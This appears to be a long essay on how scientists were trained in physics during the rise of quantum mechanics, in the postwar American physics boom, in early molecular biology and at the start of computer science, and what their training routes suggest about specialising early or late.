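*Age Dynamics in Scientific Creativity* (Jones and Weinberg, 2011) examines how old 525 laureates in physics, chemistry and medicine were when they did their prizewinning work. Before 1905, 60% of the physicists had done it before they were 40. By 2000 the figure was 19%, and hardly anyone in any of the three fields was doing such work before 30. But the physicists' age at their prizewinning work fell before it rose. Jones and Weinberg fitted smooth curves to the data, and the table gives the year in which each curve for physics peaked.

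| Measure in physics | Peak | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Prizewinning work done by age 30 | 1923, at 31% | 1905–1942 |
| Prizewinning work done by age 40 | 1934, at 78% | 1924–1944 |
| Prizewinning work with an important theoretical part | 1933, at 46% | 1925–1942 |
| Laureates with a doctorate by age 25 | 1911 | 1886–1936 |
| Leading papers' preference for recent references | 1935 | 1930–1940 |

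The peaks roughly coincide with the years when physicists were building quantum mechanics, and neither chemistry nor medicine shows a similar rise. But the sample has only 182 physicists for more than a century, so 31% of a typical decade's laureates is about five people. With so few, the peak for early doctorates could lie almost anywhere in a fifty-year span.

Across all three fields, theorists did their prizewinning work about 4.4 years younger than other laureates, and a doctorate one year later went with prizewinning work 0.3 years later. The fitted equation is

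Age at prizewinning work = 31.9 + 0.304 × (age at doctorate) − 4.4 (for theorists only)

The equation predicts that a theorist who earns a doctorate at 23 will do the prize-winning work at about 34 and a half, and an experimenter who earns one at 29 will do it at nearly 41. The six extra years before the doctorate account for less than two years of that difference. This is somewhat encouraging for anyone considering a long training, but the equation describes only people who went on to win the prize.

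The turn to theory does not fully explain why physicists got younger, because the same rise and fall appears among theorists and experimenters separately. Another reason may be that older knowledge became less useful to everyone, which removed an advantage that older researchers normally have. Jones and Weinberg took the 100 most cited papers of each year, calculated how old the works they cited were, and found that physicists increasingly cited recent work. Individual physicists who had been publishing for years made the same change, so it did not come only from young people joining the field. Kuhn had asked for a systematic investigation of his remark that the inventors of new paradigms are usually young or new to the field. These findings are a good start, although Jones and Weinberg stress that they have not identified causes.

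### What the young physicists had studied

Werner Heisenberg, Wolfgang Pauli and Paul Dirac were very young by today's standards when they helped develop quantum mechanics, but all three had studied physics or mathematics for years. Heisenberg developed matrix mechanics, the first complete form of quantum mechanics, in 1925 at age 23, two years after finishing a doctorate in Munich on fluid turbulence. Pauli did his prizewinning work at 25, after a Munich doctorate on the ionized hydrogen molecule. Dirac did his at 26, after degrees in electrical engineering and mathematics at Bristol and a doctorate on quantum mechanics at Cambridge.

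The founders of quantum mechanics may not have needed all of their classical training. Jones and Weinberg mention that Heisenberg nearly failed his doctoral examination because he knew so little classical electromagnetism. In Live Science's *The Stroke of Genius Strikes Later in Modern Life*, Weinberg suggests that young physicists may have done better partly because they had never learned the older ideas. Dirac is a counterexample. His first important paper on the new theory began when he noticed that Heisenberg's strange algebra resembled Poisson brackets, which he half remembered from nineteenth-century mechanics and had to look up.

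Pauli and Dirac were field-trained researchers because both wrote their theses on quantum problems. Heisenberg is a borderline case, because he wrote his thesis on an older subject but had published on quantum theory while still a student. He and Pauli both studied under Arnold Sommerfeld, one of the few people then working at the frontier. J. Robert Oppenheimer took a similar path, according to historian David Kaiser's *Quantum Legacies* (2020). He crammed extra courses into three years at Harvard and then went to Göttingen, where Max Born was working on the new theory with Heisenberg. He published a dozen papers there and had his doctorate before he turned 23.

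Their success supports several years of broad grounding, followed by research on the new problems with someone already working on them. It does not support first completing a research career's worth of training in another discipline. But quantum mechanics was a revolution inside a mature science. Students could take courses in the mathematics it needed, and everyone agreed that a theory of the atom had to predict the right spectral lines. In a field with no such test, a 23-year-old with a radical idea may have no quick way to find out that it is wrong.

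Textbooks also appeared quickly. George Birtwistle published *The Quantum Theory of the Atom* in 1926 and *The New Quantum Mechanics* in 1928, according to *Teaching Quantum Physics in Cambridge*. A student who spent the six years from 1923 in another discipline would have missed most of the period in which a beginner could help found the theory.

### Why America wanted so many physicists

In the 1930s, the number of physics doctorates American universities awarded each year was on course to double every eighteen years. *Booms, Busts, and the World of Ideas* (Kaiser, 2012) shows that it doubled every 1.7 years between 1945 and 1951, faster than in any other subject. The number of institutions awarding the degree rose from 52 in 1950 to 148 in 1970.

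Veterans returning to university began the growth, and the Cold War kept it going. In a lecture at MIT, Kaiser (2020) quotes Henry Smyth, a Princeton physicist and member of the Atomic Energy Commission, who called scientific manpower "a war commodity" that the country should stockpile like rubber. Officials also worried about a figure from Nicholas DeWitt, a researcher at Harvard, who reported in 1955 that the Soviet Union was producing two to three times as many graduates a year in engineering and applied science as the United States. DeWitt warned at length that the two countries' degrees were hard to compare and that many Soviet students took correspondence courses, but politicians and journalists repeated the ratio without these warnings.

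DeWitt's tables showed that the ratio covered engineering, agriculture and health, but not science or mathematics. In physics the United States was ahead by two to one. But when the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957, physicists saw an opportunity. I. I. Rabi urged President Eisenhower to use the launch as a reason to train more scientists. Hans Bethe repeated DeWitt's ratio in radio talks, although his penciled notes on the scripts show that he didn't know where it came from.

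Less than a year after Sputnik, Congress passed the National Defense Education Act, which provided about $1 billion and paid for some 1,750 new graduate fellowships a year. At the time, the whole country awarded 2,500 doctorates a year in engineering, mathematics and the physical sciences. The sense of urgency after Sputnik had large effects, but much of it came from a statistic that hardly anyone had checked.

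In the rush, universities trained more students at once and the content of the training changed, but each student's training did not get shorter. Students who finished in 1974, many of whom had started near the height of the boom, took about as long as today's students do.

### From interpretation to calculation

Before the war, students of quantum mechanics spent a lot of time on what the theory meant. It gives only the probabilities of different results, and physicists disagreed about whether anything definite lay behind them. In his course at Berkeley, Oppenheimer discussed such problems at length before he showed his students how to calculate anything. Graduate students at Caltech kept shared notebooks of their examiners' questions, and in the 1930s some of these questions asked them to explain the nature of observation. In 1953 a student complained that his work on "paradoxes and queer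 logical points" had been useless, because the examiners had asked only about standard calculations.

To see whether class size was related to this, Kaiser compared lecture notes from graduate courses at different universities in the 1950s. Where he had no enrollment records, he estimated class size from the number of doctorates the department awarded four and five years later. The estimates matched the actual numbers wherever he could check. In classes three times as large, the share of time spent on interpretation was about one-fifth as large. These figures are rough because he cites only about nine sets of notes.

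Kaiser and his assistants copied all 6,261 problems from 33 American textbooks of 1949 to 1979 and recorded whether each required a calculation or an explanation in words. Only about 10% required students to go beyond the equations. Two of the early textbooks were by Leonard Schiff and David Bohm, former members of Oppenheimer's group at Berkeley. Schiff introduced the Schrödinger equation, the central equation of quantum mechanics, on page 21, while Bohm spent several chapters on conceptual puzzles and reached it on page 191. Reviewers praised both books, but Schiff's went through three editions and became the standard text, because its problems suited large classes. Bohm's had no new edition in his lifetime. Politics may explain part of that, since Princeton forced him out after he refused to name names to a congressional committee.

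### Was it urgency or numbers?

Lothar Nordheim's quantum mechanics course at Duke in the spring of 1950 is the best single piece of evidence that urgency alone did not narrow the teaching. Nordheim had directed physics at the Oak Ridge laboratory, part of the atomic bomb project, and that autumn he went to work full-time on the hydrogen bomb. Yet he raised the problem of causality in his first lecture to about a dozen students, and spent two more lectures on a single experiment that shows how strange the theory is. Bethe had also worked on the bomb, but with a larger class at Cornell he dealt with attempts to get around the uncertainty principle in one remark.

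A contrast between two lecturers could reflect individual taste, so comparisons between countries are more informative. Kaiser found that British and Soviet textbooks also contained few discussion problems while enrollments were surging. Authors in France, West Germany and Austria, which had no large surge, kept writing long chapters on interpretation. France is an especially useful case because it was developing its own atomic bomb in the 1950s without such a surge. Still, these countries also had different philosophical traditions, and West Germany and Austria had no bomb programs, so the comparison does not fully separate the effect of enrollment from the effect of urgency.

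Teaching changed back when enrollments fell. Stanford admitted 37 new graduate students in physics in 1969 and 18 in 1970. By 1972 it had nearly doubled the share of examination problems that called for short answers or essays, to 40%, and had started a seminar on speculations in physics. New textbooks also included more discussion. This fits the explanation that large enrollments had changed the teaching, but military demand for physicists was falling at the same time.

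Large student numbers therefore seem to have been the more direct cause, and urgency mattered mostly because it increased them. Essays take a long time to mark, and a lecturer can hardly discuss causality with a hundred students. If this is right, an urgent field could still teach broadly as long as it had enough experienced teachers for small groups, but a young field that grows very fast is unlikely to have them.

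The large number of students may also have narrowed research. In the early 1950s Berkeley dismissed a young theorist because his problems in quantum field theory were too hard to divide into theses, and more than 200 graduate students needed topics. The head of department considered his work perfectly adequate. More students also meant more papers. The *Physical Review*, the leading American journal, published fewer than 5,000 pages in 1951 and more than 30,000 in 1974. In 1970 its editors divided it into four journals by specialty, after years of resistance from physicists who wanted to keep the subject together. Much of this specialization seems to have come from the number of people publishing at once, whereas Jones attributes specialization to the growing depth of knowledge.

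### What the narrowing cost

Kaiser rejects the idea that physics teaching had been dumbed down. The problems for beginning graduate students in later editions of Schiff's book would have stumped leading physicists a decade or two earlier. Physicists of the period used large new accelerators to find new particles at a rapidly growing rate. Murray Gell-Mann, who received his doctorate in 1951, proposed quarks in 1964, and Robert Schrieffer was still a graduate student when he helped explain superconductivity in 1957. By most measures of productivity, and some of originality, the boom was a great success.

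If the rushed training after 1945 held physics back, it most likely did so in the foundations of quantum theory. In 1964 John Bell proved that certain measurements could settle part of the old argument about interpretation. If particles have definite properties before they are measured, and distant measurements cannot affect one another, the results can agree only up to a certain limit. Quantum mechanics predicts that they will exceed it. Few physicists paid attention at first. John Clauser and Stuart Freedman published the first test in 1972, and their results matched the quantum prediction. Clauser shared the 2022 Nobel Prize in Physics for this line of work. Bell's proof used a version of a thought experiment from Bohm's neglected textbook.

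This suggests that a generation trained mainly to calculate overlooked an important problem within its reach, since the proof is short and needs little mathematics. But class discussions might not have helped much. The physicists who argued about interpretation throughout the 1930s had not found the proof either, and most of Oppenheimer's students, who heard a great deal about the uncertainty principle, did not go on to work on foundations.

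The teaching habits that high enrollments produced also lasted for decades after enrollments fell. According to Baily and Finkelstein (2014), many teachers of introductory quantum physics still choose not to emphasize interpretation. People usually teach what they learned, so the first large group of students in a young field may determine what later students think the subject is about.

### The collapse in jobs

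Until the mid-1960s, the American Institute of Physics' job placement service had more employers than applicants. By 1968 there were nearly four applicants for each job, and in 1971 there were 1,053 applicants for 53 jobs. The Defense Department had begun to doubt that it gained much from paying for basic research, and Congress was cutting spending on both defense and education. The government had also stopped exempting graduate students from the draft. New physics doctorates peaked in 1971 and had fallen by 47% by 1980, compared with a fall of 8% for all subjects over the same period.

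Someone who started a doctorate in 1965 because the country needed physicists would have finished just as the jobs ran out. The training probably kept some of its value, since employers outside physics can use people who calculate well, and they may have wanted that skill more than a deep understanding of the uncertainty principle. When a field stops hiring, narrow training in a widely useful skill can protect people better than a broad education in that field.

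Officials repeated the mistake in 1986, when the National Science Foundation began predicting, without considering demand, that the country would be short of 675,000 scientists and engineers by 2010. The number of physics doctorates rose almost to its earlier peak, then fell again after the Cold War ended. Kaiser quotes a National Research Council panel, which concluded that no such forecast had been accurate since the attempts began in the 1950s. A student choosing how to train has good reason to look at who is hiring now and what else she could do with the same skills, and to give little weight to official predictions about the job market in the year she will graduate.

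## Molecular biology from the 1930s to the 1960s

Some of the physicists who trained while quantum mechanics was developing moved to biology, where nobody knew what genes consisted of or how they copied themselves. Molecular biology, the field they helped to start, explains heredity and other processes of life through the structure and behavior of large molecules, mainly proteins and nucleic acids such as DNA. In the early 1930s it had no textbooks, departments or name. The people who joined in the 1940s and 1950s are better evidence about training than the founders, whom advocates of foundational training often cite. The founders of any field have to train in another one, but by the 1940s a student could either enter molecular biology directly or train in physics or chemistry first.

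### Weaver's money

In 1932 the Rockefeller Foundation, one of the main private funders of American science, hired Warren Weaver to run its natural sciences division. Weaver was a mathematician who had to teach himself biology, according to the Rockefeller Archive Center. He saw his task as encouraging scientists to apply the tools of the physical sciences "to the problems of living matter" (quoted in the Rockefeller Foundation's *Warren Weaver comes to the Foundation*). In 1938 he coined the term "molecular biology" for research the foundation was already funding.

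Kohler's *The Management of Science* describes how unusual this was. Rockefeller officers had mostly paid for buildings and endowments, partly because they feared being accused of dictating to scientists. One of their boards gave $16 million to the natural sciences between 1923 and 1929, of which only 1.6% went directly to research. Weaver picked the problems himself and looked for competent people to work on them. He supported X-ray crystallography, ultracentrifuges (which separate molecules by spinning them very fast) and the use of isotopes as tracers.

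His fellowships also helped scientists change fields. The foundation paid for the physicist Max Delbrück to study with Niels Bohr in 1931, and in 1937 it offered him a second fellowship, in biology, even though he had not applied for one.

Kay (1993), in *The Molecular Vision of Life*, attributes the growth of the field to a systematic effort by such sponsors and a few leading scientists. She counted 18 Nobel Prizes in and around molecular biology between 1953 and 1965, and found that the foundation had supported 17 of the winners. *A report on scientific branch creation* gives the number as 15 of 18, and says the money came on average more than nineteen years before the prize. Either figure suggests that Weaver chose people well. But neither count includes the people he paid to enter biology who then achieved little, so the counts can't show how often such a move succeeded.

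### A physicist, a physician and a microbiologist

Hayes (1993) recounts in *Max Ludwig Henning Delbrück* that Delbrück began in astronomy, gave up a thesis on exploding stars because the mathematics was too difficult for him, and took his doctorate in 1930 on the chemical bond in lithium. In Copenhagen he heard Bohr suggest that biology might have its own version of the uncertainty principle, in which an observer could study an organism as a living thing or as a collection of molecules, but not as both at once. Delbrück decided to learn some biology to find out whether this was true.

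Neither Delbrück nor anyone else found such a principle. Erwin Schrödinger's *What Is Life?* (1944) made Delbrück's early work on the gene famous and attracted more physicists who hoped that living matter would reveal new laws of physics. Much of the physicists' enthusiasm for biology therefore rested on a mistaken hope, though it led to productive work.

At Caltech in 1937, Delbrück first tried to join the world's leading group in fruit-fly genetics, but he found its jargon too difficult to master in a reasonable time. He then came across Emory Ellis, who was studying bacteriophages (phages), the viruses that infect bacteria. Ellis needed only simple materials, and a single phage could produce a hundred or more offspring in half an hour. A newcomer could do original work on phages almost at once, whereas fly genetics, by then about a quarter of a century old, required much more learning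 first.

Salvador Luria and Alfred Hershey, with Delbrück, formed the core of what became known as the phage group. Luria had qualified as a doctor in Turin in 1935, according to Augustana's *Recipe for Luria Broth*. Genes to Genomes' *Luria Delbruck jackpots and epiphanies* describes him as bored with medicine and dabbling in physics while he trained in radiology in Rome. Hershey was a microbiologist, which left Delbrück as the only physicist of the three. Hayes reports that Delbrück called them two enemy aliens and "another misfit in society."

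An experiment that Luria and Delbrück published in 1943 shows what the mixture could do. When phages attack a culture of bacteria, a few bacteria usually survive and pass on their resistance. Either contact with the virus causes the resistance, or some bacteria had already mutated by chance. Luria saw that he could distinguish these explanations by growing many small cultures separately and comparing the number of survivors in each. If the virus causes resistance, each bacterium has the same small chance of surviving, so the counts should follow a Poisson distribution, in which the variance equals the mean. If the mutations happen before contact, a culture in which one occurred early will contain many resistant descendants, so the variance will far exceed the mean.

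In one set of twenty bacterial cultures, eleven had no survivors and one had 107. The variance, about 700, was far larger than the mean of about 11, so the mutations had arisen before the bacteria were exposed to the virus. Luria had the idea and did the experiments, and Delbrück worked out the mathematics. A biologist with good training in statistics could presumably have done both, but few biologists of the time had such training.

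### Three weeks at Cold Spring Harbor

Until 1944 most phage researchers used strains they had isolated themselves, which made their results hard to compare. Delbrück persuaded them to concentrate on seven phages, named T1 to T7, that all infect the same strain of bacteria. In the summer of 1945 he began teaching phage methods at a laboratory in Cold Spring Harbor, New York.

The Long Island Biological Association's *Annual Report of the Biological Laboratory* (1945) prints the outline of the first phage course. It ran from 23 July to 11 August, with nine half-days of laboratory work and nine of discussing the results. Students started by growing and counting phages, went on to isolate resistant bacteria, and ended by infecting bacteria with two kinds of phage at once. Delbrück gave applicants an admission test, which required them to know some calculus, understand exponential functions,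 and multiply and divide large numbers.

They needed the mathematics because nobody could count phages directly. A student would dilute a sample, spread it over a layer of bacteria and count the clear spots, called plaques, where a phage had multiplied and killed its neighbors. If 0.1 milliliters of a sample diluted a million times gave 150 plaques, the original contained 1.5 billion phages per milliliter. To study what one phage does inside one bacterium, the student also had to know how many bacteria had caught more than one. If each bacterium catches m phages on average, the share that catches none is

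e^(−m)

With an average of 0.1 phages per bacterium, about 90% of the bacteria escape infection, and 95% of the infected ones carry a single phage. With an average of 5, fewer than 1% escape, and nearly all the rest carry several phages.

The course had six students in 1945 and twelve in 1946, many of them biochemists. The twelve worked in pairs to save materials, and the Long Island Biological Association (1946) reported that they learned a good deal from each other. One of them, the bacteriologist Mark Adams, was teaching the course by the following summer. The fifteen students of 1947 included the physicists Leo Szilard and Philip Morrison (Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, 1947). Morrison went back to physics, while Szilard stayed on with the chemist Aaron Novick to try crossing two of the viruses.

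Three weeks was enough for these students because they already knew how to do research. A new graduate would probably have got much less from the course. Of the 47 students in the first four years, 30 were active researchers with doctorates and most of the others were graduate students (Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, 1948). Gunther Stent, who had just finished a doctorate in physical chemistry, took the course in July 1948. By the end of the summer he had derived an equation for how antibodies inactivate phages and fitted it to his own measurements.

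The course ran for 26 years and taught well over 400 people. Of the about 130 who took it in the first ten years, at least 30 became recognized phage researchers or bacterial geneticists, according to Hayes's memoir chapter *Cold Spring Harbor and the Phage and Phycomyces Courses* (1993). That is nearly a quarter, which is impressive for a three-week course, but people who gave up part of a summer to study phages were already interested in them. Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory (1968) claimed in its report that many distinguished investigators had learned there what was important to work on. This may well be true, but the laboratory was not a neutral judge.

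The course seems to have helped most by giving people from different disciplines a common method, which a young field usually lacks. A biochemist in Philadelphia and a physicist in Indiana could check each other's results because they had learned the same techniques and used the same viruses. *Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory Courses in Phage and Bacterial Genetics* (Maloy, 2024) similarly credits the phage course and its successors with spreading new methods to laboratories around the world.

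In *The development of a scientific specialty* (1972), the sociologist Nicholas Mullins used the phage group to work out how a specialty grows. He later generalized this into a model in which scattered researchers start to communicate, then form a tight cluster around a few leaders and their students, and finally disperse as the students succeed and set up their own groups. According to Quality Research International's *Social Research Glossary*, a cluster in this model needs a research program to succeed, and most clusters fail. Joining a lively group is therefore risky for a newcomer, even if the training is good. Historians also have a much harder time finding students from the clusters that failed.

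### Proteins in Cambridge, bacteria in Paris

Other parts of the field needed a much longer preparation. In Cambridge, Max Perutz used X-rays to study hemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in blood. A crystal scatters X-rays into a pattern of spots that depends on where its atoms are. To calculate the atoms' positions, a crystallographer needs both the strength of each scattered wave and its phase, meaning where its peaks fall relative to those of the other waves, but a photograph records only the strength. Perutz started in 1936 and solved this problem in 1953 by attaching heavy atoms such as mercury to the protein and working out the phases from the changes in the spots. He had a rough structure of hemoglobin by 1959, 23 years after he began.

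No three-week course could have taught anyone to do this. Perutz trained in the field itself rather than in another discipline first, and he was an extreme specialist. He arrived in Cambridge at 22 with a chemistry degree from Vienna and wrote his doctoral thesis on hemoglobin. His colleague John Kendrew, who solved the structure of the simpler protein myoglobin, had studied chemistry and spent the war on military research before he joined Perutz at about 29. Francis Crick was measuring the viscosity of water for a physics doctorate when a German bomb destroyed his apparatus. He designed naval mines during the war and moved to biology at 31.

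The three leading researchers at the Pasteur Institute in Paris came from biology and medicine rather than physics. André Lwoff had spent his early career studying single-celled animals. Jacques Monod was a zoologist who wrote his doctoral thesis on how bacteria grow when given two sugars. François Jacob had wanted to be a surgeon, but severe wounds in Normandy in 1944 made that impossible. He joined Lwoff's laboratory in 1950, at 30, knowing very little science. By 1961, he and Monod had explained how a bacterium switches genes on and off, starting from a puzzle in Monod's thesis. Their group exchanged people with Delbrück's, which gave them access to the phage methods.

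### Three newcomers in the summer of 1948

James Watson is the best-known case of early specialization in this field. He had a zoology degree from Chicago at 19, began a doctorate under Luria in 1947 and finished it at 22, with a thesis on phages damaged by X-rays. In the summer of 1948, while he was doing experiments for it at Cold Spring Harbor, Stent, who was 24, and Seymour Benzer, who was 26 and had a new doctorate in solid-state physics, took the phage course there. All three began phage research within about a year of each other, so comparing them is close to the fair comparison that founders can't provide, though it involves only three people.

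Watson and Crick published the double-helix structure of DNA in 1953. In 1955, Benzer showed that mutations could occur at many separate places within one gene, some only a few DNA bases apart. Until then, many geneticists had pictured the gene as an indivisible bead. Benzer crossed huge numbers of mutant phages and looked for very rare normal offspring. Stent did good work on phages and wrote an important textbook, but made no comparable discovery.

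| | Watson | Benzer |
|---|---|---|
| First degree | 1947 | 1942 |
| Started on phages | 1947 | 1948 |
| Best-known result | 1953 | 1955 |
| Years from starting on phages | 6 | 7 |
| Years from first degree | 6 | 13 |

The two routes took about the same time after entering the field, but Watson was seven years ahead counting from the first degree, partly because Benzer worked on semiconductors during the war. It is hard to say whether physics helped Benzer. He thought about genes in terms of resolving power, as an optical physicist would, but his experiment needed only phage genetics and a lot of counting.

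Watson's narrow training did cause trouble. In November 1951 he heard Rosalind Franklin, a physical chemist in London taking X-ray photographs of DNA, describe how much water her samples contained. He took no notes and misremembered the figure. He and Crick then built a model with three chains and the phosphates on the inside, and Franklin saw at once that it couldn't hold the water. For the successful model they relied on Franklin's measurements, on Crick's knowledge of how helices scatter X-rays, and on Jerry Donohue, a crystallographer in their office, who told them that the textbooks showed the bases in the wrong chemical form. But a thorough education in chemistry didn't guarantee a correct model either. Linus Pauling, probably the best structural chemist alive, published his own three-chain model in early 1953, also with the phosphates inside, and it was wrong for chemical reasons that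 a chemist of his ability should have noticed.

Several of the field's best results came from pairs like Watson and Crick, in which one partner had trained in the field and the other outside it. In 1958 Matthew Meselson, a physical chemist, and Franklin Stahl, a phage geneticist, showed that each new DNA molecule keeps one strand of the old one. They grew bacteria in heavy nitrogen, moved them to ordinary nitrogen, and found after one generation that all the DNA had an intermediate density. Meselson contributed the method of separating DNA by density, and both men were interested in replication. They had to learn enough of each other's subjects to talk to one another, but neither had to master both.

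The entrants also tended to change fields again. Delbrück left phages in the early 1950s to study how a fungus responds to light, though this work never became as important as his phage research. Benzer took up the behavior of flies in the 1960s, and Stent and Crick both ended up studying the nervous system. A first change of field may make the next one easier, or people who have already moved once may simply be restless.

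### What the prizewinners had studied

The table covers 25 people who won Nobel Prizes between 1958 and 1978 for work on genes, viruses, nucleic acids or the structures of hemoglobin and myoglobin. The number after each name is the winner's approximate age when they began that kind of work. A broader list would include the protein chemist Frederick Sanger.

| Subject of doctorate | Winners and age at entry |
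|---|---|
| Physics | Delbrück 31, Wilkins 29 |
| Chemistry | Holley 34, Khorana 30 |
| Biochemistry | Tatum 27, Nirenberg 32 |
| Medicine | Luria 26, Jacob 30, Nathans 30, Smith 31, Dulbecco 33, Kornberg 36, Ochoa 49 |
| Genetics, bacteriology or zoology | Hershey 27, Beadle 31, Lwoff 47 |
| A problem in the new field itself | Watson 19, Lederberg 20, Perutz 22, Temin 22, Baltimore 23, Arber 24, Monod 27, Kendrew 29, Crick 31 |

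Only two of the 25 had doctorates in physics, or three if Crick's unfinished one counts, while seven had come from medicine. Hardly anyone concludes from this history that researchers should go to medical school, though that would follow if winners' backgrounds were a good guide to training. Like the doctors who went to Bethesda, Jacob and the later winners Daniel Nathans and Hamilton Smith learned to do laboratory research after their medical training.

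Nine winners wrote their theses on the new field's problems, and their median age at entry was 23, compared with 31 for the others. They made up 6 of the 19 winners up to 1969 and 3 of the 6 in 1975 and 1978, a rise one would expect once a field has its own teachers. But outsiders could still win, as Walter Gilbert, a theoretical physicist who switched at 28, did in 1980 for a way of reading DNA sequences.

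The table leaves out everyone who failed, but Mullins gives a rough breakdown of everyone who entered one part of the field. Hayes reports it in another chapter, *Return to Caltech* (1993): up to 1953, about as many recruits to phage research came from the physical sciences as from biology. If physics had been a much better preparation, more of the second generation's prizes should have gone to the physical scientists. The prizewinners in the table who joined American phage research between 1945 and 1953 are Watson, from zoology, and Renato Dulbecco, from medicine. Two prizes are far too few to show that biologists did better, particularly as many people thought Benzer deserved one, but they count slightly against the idea that physicists had a large advantage.

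### Cracking the genetic code

Physicists might have expected to do well on the genetic code. DNA has four bases and proteins contain twenty kinds of amino acid, so some rule must translate sequences of one into sequences of the other. Pairs of bases give only 4 × 4 = 16 combinations, which is too few, while triplets give 4 × 4 × 4 = 64, far more than needed. That left the question of why there are exactly twenty amino acids.

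George Gamow, a physicist known for his work on the Big Bang, proposed an answer within months of the double helix's publication. He noticed diamond-shaped gaps between the bases and suggested that each kind of gap fitted one amino acid. A diamond has one base at the top, one at the bottom and a bonded pair across the middle. The pair can be of two types, and four bases can fill the top and bottom in ten ways if the order doesn't matter. That makes 2 × 10 = 20 kinds of diamond.

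Neighboring diamonds share bases, however, so some amino acids could never be next to each other. Biochemists were beginning to publish the sequences of real proteins, which contained pairs that Gamow's code didn't allow. In 1957 Sydney Brenner used the known sequences to rule out every overlapping code of this type. Each triplet in such a code can have only four possible triplets before it and four after it. When Brenner counted how many triplets each amino acid would need to account for its known neighbors, the total was more than the 64 possible.

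Crick, John Griffith and Leslie Orgel proposed an even more elegant code that year. If triplets follow one another without punctuation, a cell might start reading in the wrong place. They supposed that only some triplets have a meaning, and that reading these out of step always produces nonsense. That rules out AAA, because AAAAAA would make sense from the wrong starting point, and likewise CCC, GGG and TTT. The remaining 60 triplets fall into groups of three, such as ACG, CGA and GAC, that turn into one another when one of them is repeated and read out of step. At most one from each group can have a meaning, so the maximum is 60 ÷ 3 = 20. Mathematicians took up the theory of these "comma-free" codes, and Delbrück wrote a paper on the subject with two mathematicians.

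Meanwhile, biochemists were studying how cells make proteins. Paul Zamecnik, a physician in Boston, had spent the 1950s getting the contents of broken cells to assemble proteins in a test tube. His group found the small RNA molecules that carry amino acids into place, which Crick had independently predicted. Marshall Nirenberg and Heinrich Matthaei built a similar system from bacteria. Nirenberg was a biochemist at the NIH whose thesis had been on how tumor cells take up sugar, and Matthaei was a German plant physiologist. Nirenberg did not belong to the club Gamow had founded to work on the genetic code, which had twenty regular members, one for each amino acid.

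They destroyed the DNA in their mixture so that it could make no new messages, then added RNA of their own choosing. In May 1961 Matthaei tried an artificial RNA made only of uracil (U), the base that RNA has in place of DNA's T. He tested different radioactive amino acids to see which would end up in protein. Phenylalanine did, at several hundred times the background level, so UUU had to mean phenylalanine, even though the comma-free code did not allow UUU to mean anything.

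Nirenberg's group and a rival group in New York then made RNA from random mixtures of bases. If five-sixths of the bases are U and one-sixth are G, UUU should make up (5/6)³ of the triplets, or 125 in 216, and each arrangement of two U's and one G should make up 25 in 216. If the system takes in about a fifth as much valine as phenylalanine, valine probably has a triplet with two U's and one G, but this method can't distinguish between UUG, UGU and GUU. Nirenberg and Philip Leder settled such questions in 1964 by testing single triplets. Har Gobind Khorana, an organic chemist, used his skill in synthesis to make RNA with a known repeating order. By 1966 the groups had worked out nearly the whole code, and Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory (1966) devoted its annual symposium to it.

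Of the 64 triplets, 61 stand for an amino acid, and several often stand for the same one. The theorists had wrongly assumed that the code would be economical and that the number twenty needed a mathematical explanation. They were used to problems in which an elegant answer is more likely to be right, but evolution can keep an inelegant code as long as it works.

Still, Gamow had made the code a clear problem that people could discuss without knowing the chemistry. In 1961 Crick, Brenner and two colleagues used Benzer's phage mutants to show that cells read the bases in threes from a fixed starting point. Adding one or two bases to a gene ruined it, but adding three often restored its function. Crick had learned phage genetics by then, and his experiments were much more successful than his attempts to deduce the code from numerical patterns.

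### The dispute over the physicists

The phage group told its own history in *Phage and the Origins of Molecular Biology*, a volume of essays that John Cairns, Stent and Watson edited for Delbrück's sixtieth birthday in 1966. In this account, physicists brought rigor and an interest in fundamental questions to a subject that had lacked both. Kendrew objected the next year, in a review for *Scientific American*, that the book left out a second tradition. Crystallographers had been studying the structure of biological molecules since the 1930s, mostly in Britain, with little interest in phages or new laws of physics. Kendrew had a personal stake, but the work on hemoglobin and myoglobin supports his objection.

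Biochemists had a stronger complaint. Many resented the name "molecular biology" because they were already studying how cells make proteins and copy DNA. Seymour Cohen, who took the phage course in 1946, later argued that the field had biochemical origins too. A group of British experts wrote in 1968 that molecular biology rested largely on the concepts of physics, chemistry and mathematics, and Olby (1990), in *The Molecular Revolution in Biology*, points out that they did not mention biology. In 1944 Oswald Avery and two colleagues at the Rockefeller Institute, all medically trained, found strong evidence that genes consist of DNA. Two members of Avery's laboratory took the phage course in its first two years, but the phage group gave the result little weight until Hershey and Martha Chase supported it with phage experiments in 1952.

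Later historians asked why the physicists' version had been so persuasive. Abir-Am, in *The politics of macromolecules*, treats the quarrel with the biochemists as partly a contest over authority in the new science. She had earlier criticized Weaver's program for favoring physical techniques over more ambitious theoretical biology. Kay's emphasis on sponsors supports a similar view. Evelyn Fox Keller argued in 1990 that biologists borrowed the prestige of physics, as well as its language and ambitions, when physicists had great public authority. Michel Morange's *A History of Molecular Biology* credits the physicists with techniques and a certain attitude, but presents the field chiefly as a meeting of genetics and biochemistry.

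If Weaver preferred people with a physical approach, and editors and colleagues listened more readily to physicists, then some of their success in biology came from money and prestige that a biology student with the same ideas would not have had. A comparison of training routes that ignored this would overstate the benefit of the physicists' training.

Some of what they brought is easier to credit because particular results depended on it. Crick needed the mathematics of diffraction, Khorana needed organic synthesis, and Luria needed someone who could calculate the distribution of mutants. This knowledge was specific, and much of it could come from a collaborator. The case for a physicist's general way of thinking is weaker. It helped Delbrück choose a simple organism and insist on counting, but it also led him to look for a new uncertainty principle and led Gamow to try to explain the number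 of amino acids, twenty, by the geometry of diamond-shaped gaps in DNA.

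## Computer science from the 1940s to the 1970s

Students had to wait longer for direct training in computing than in molecular biology, where it was available within about ten years of the field's beginnings. The first electronic computers were running by the late 1940s, but Cambridge didn't start its diploma in the subject until 1953, and Purdue formed the first American computer science department in 1962, according to *What Kind of Person Wins the Turing Award?* (Shangguan, Zheng and Luo, 2021). Until then, nearly everyone in the field had trained in another subject or learned on the job.

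### Before there were degrees

Many early researchers turned to computers because they had something to calculate. Maurice Wilkes, who built one of the first practical computers at Cambridge, was a physicist. Richard Hamming was a mathematician who started out running calculations for the atomic bomb at Los Alamos, and Peter Naur was an astronomer who computed orbits. A few came from much more distant fields. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, had a doctorate in political science, and Tony Hoare, who invented a widely used sorting method, had studied classics.

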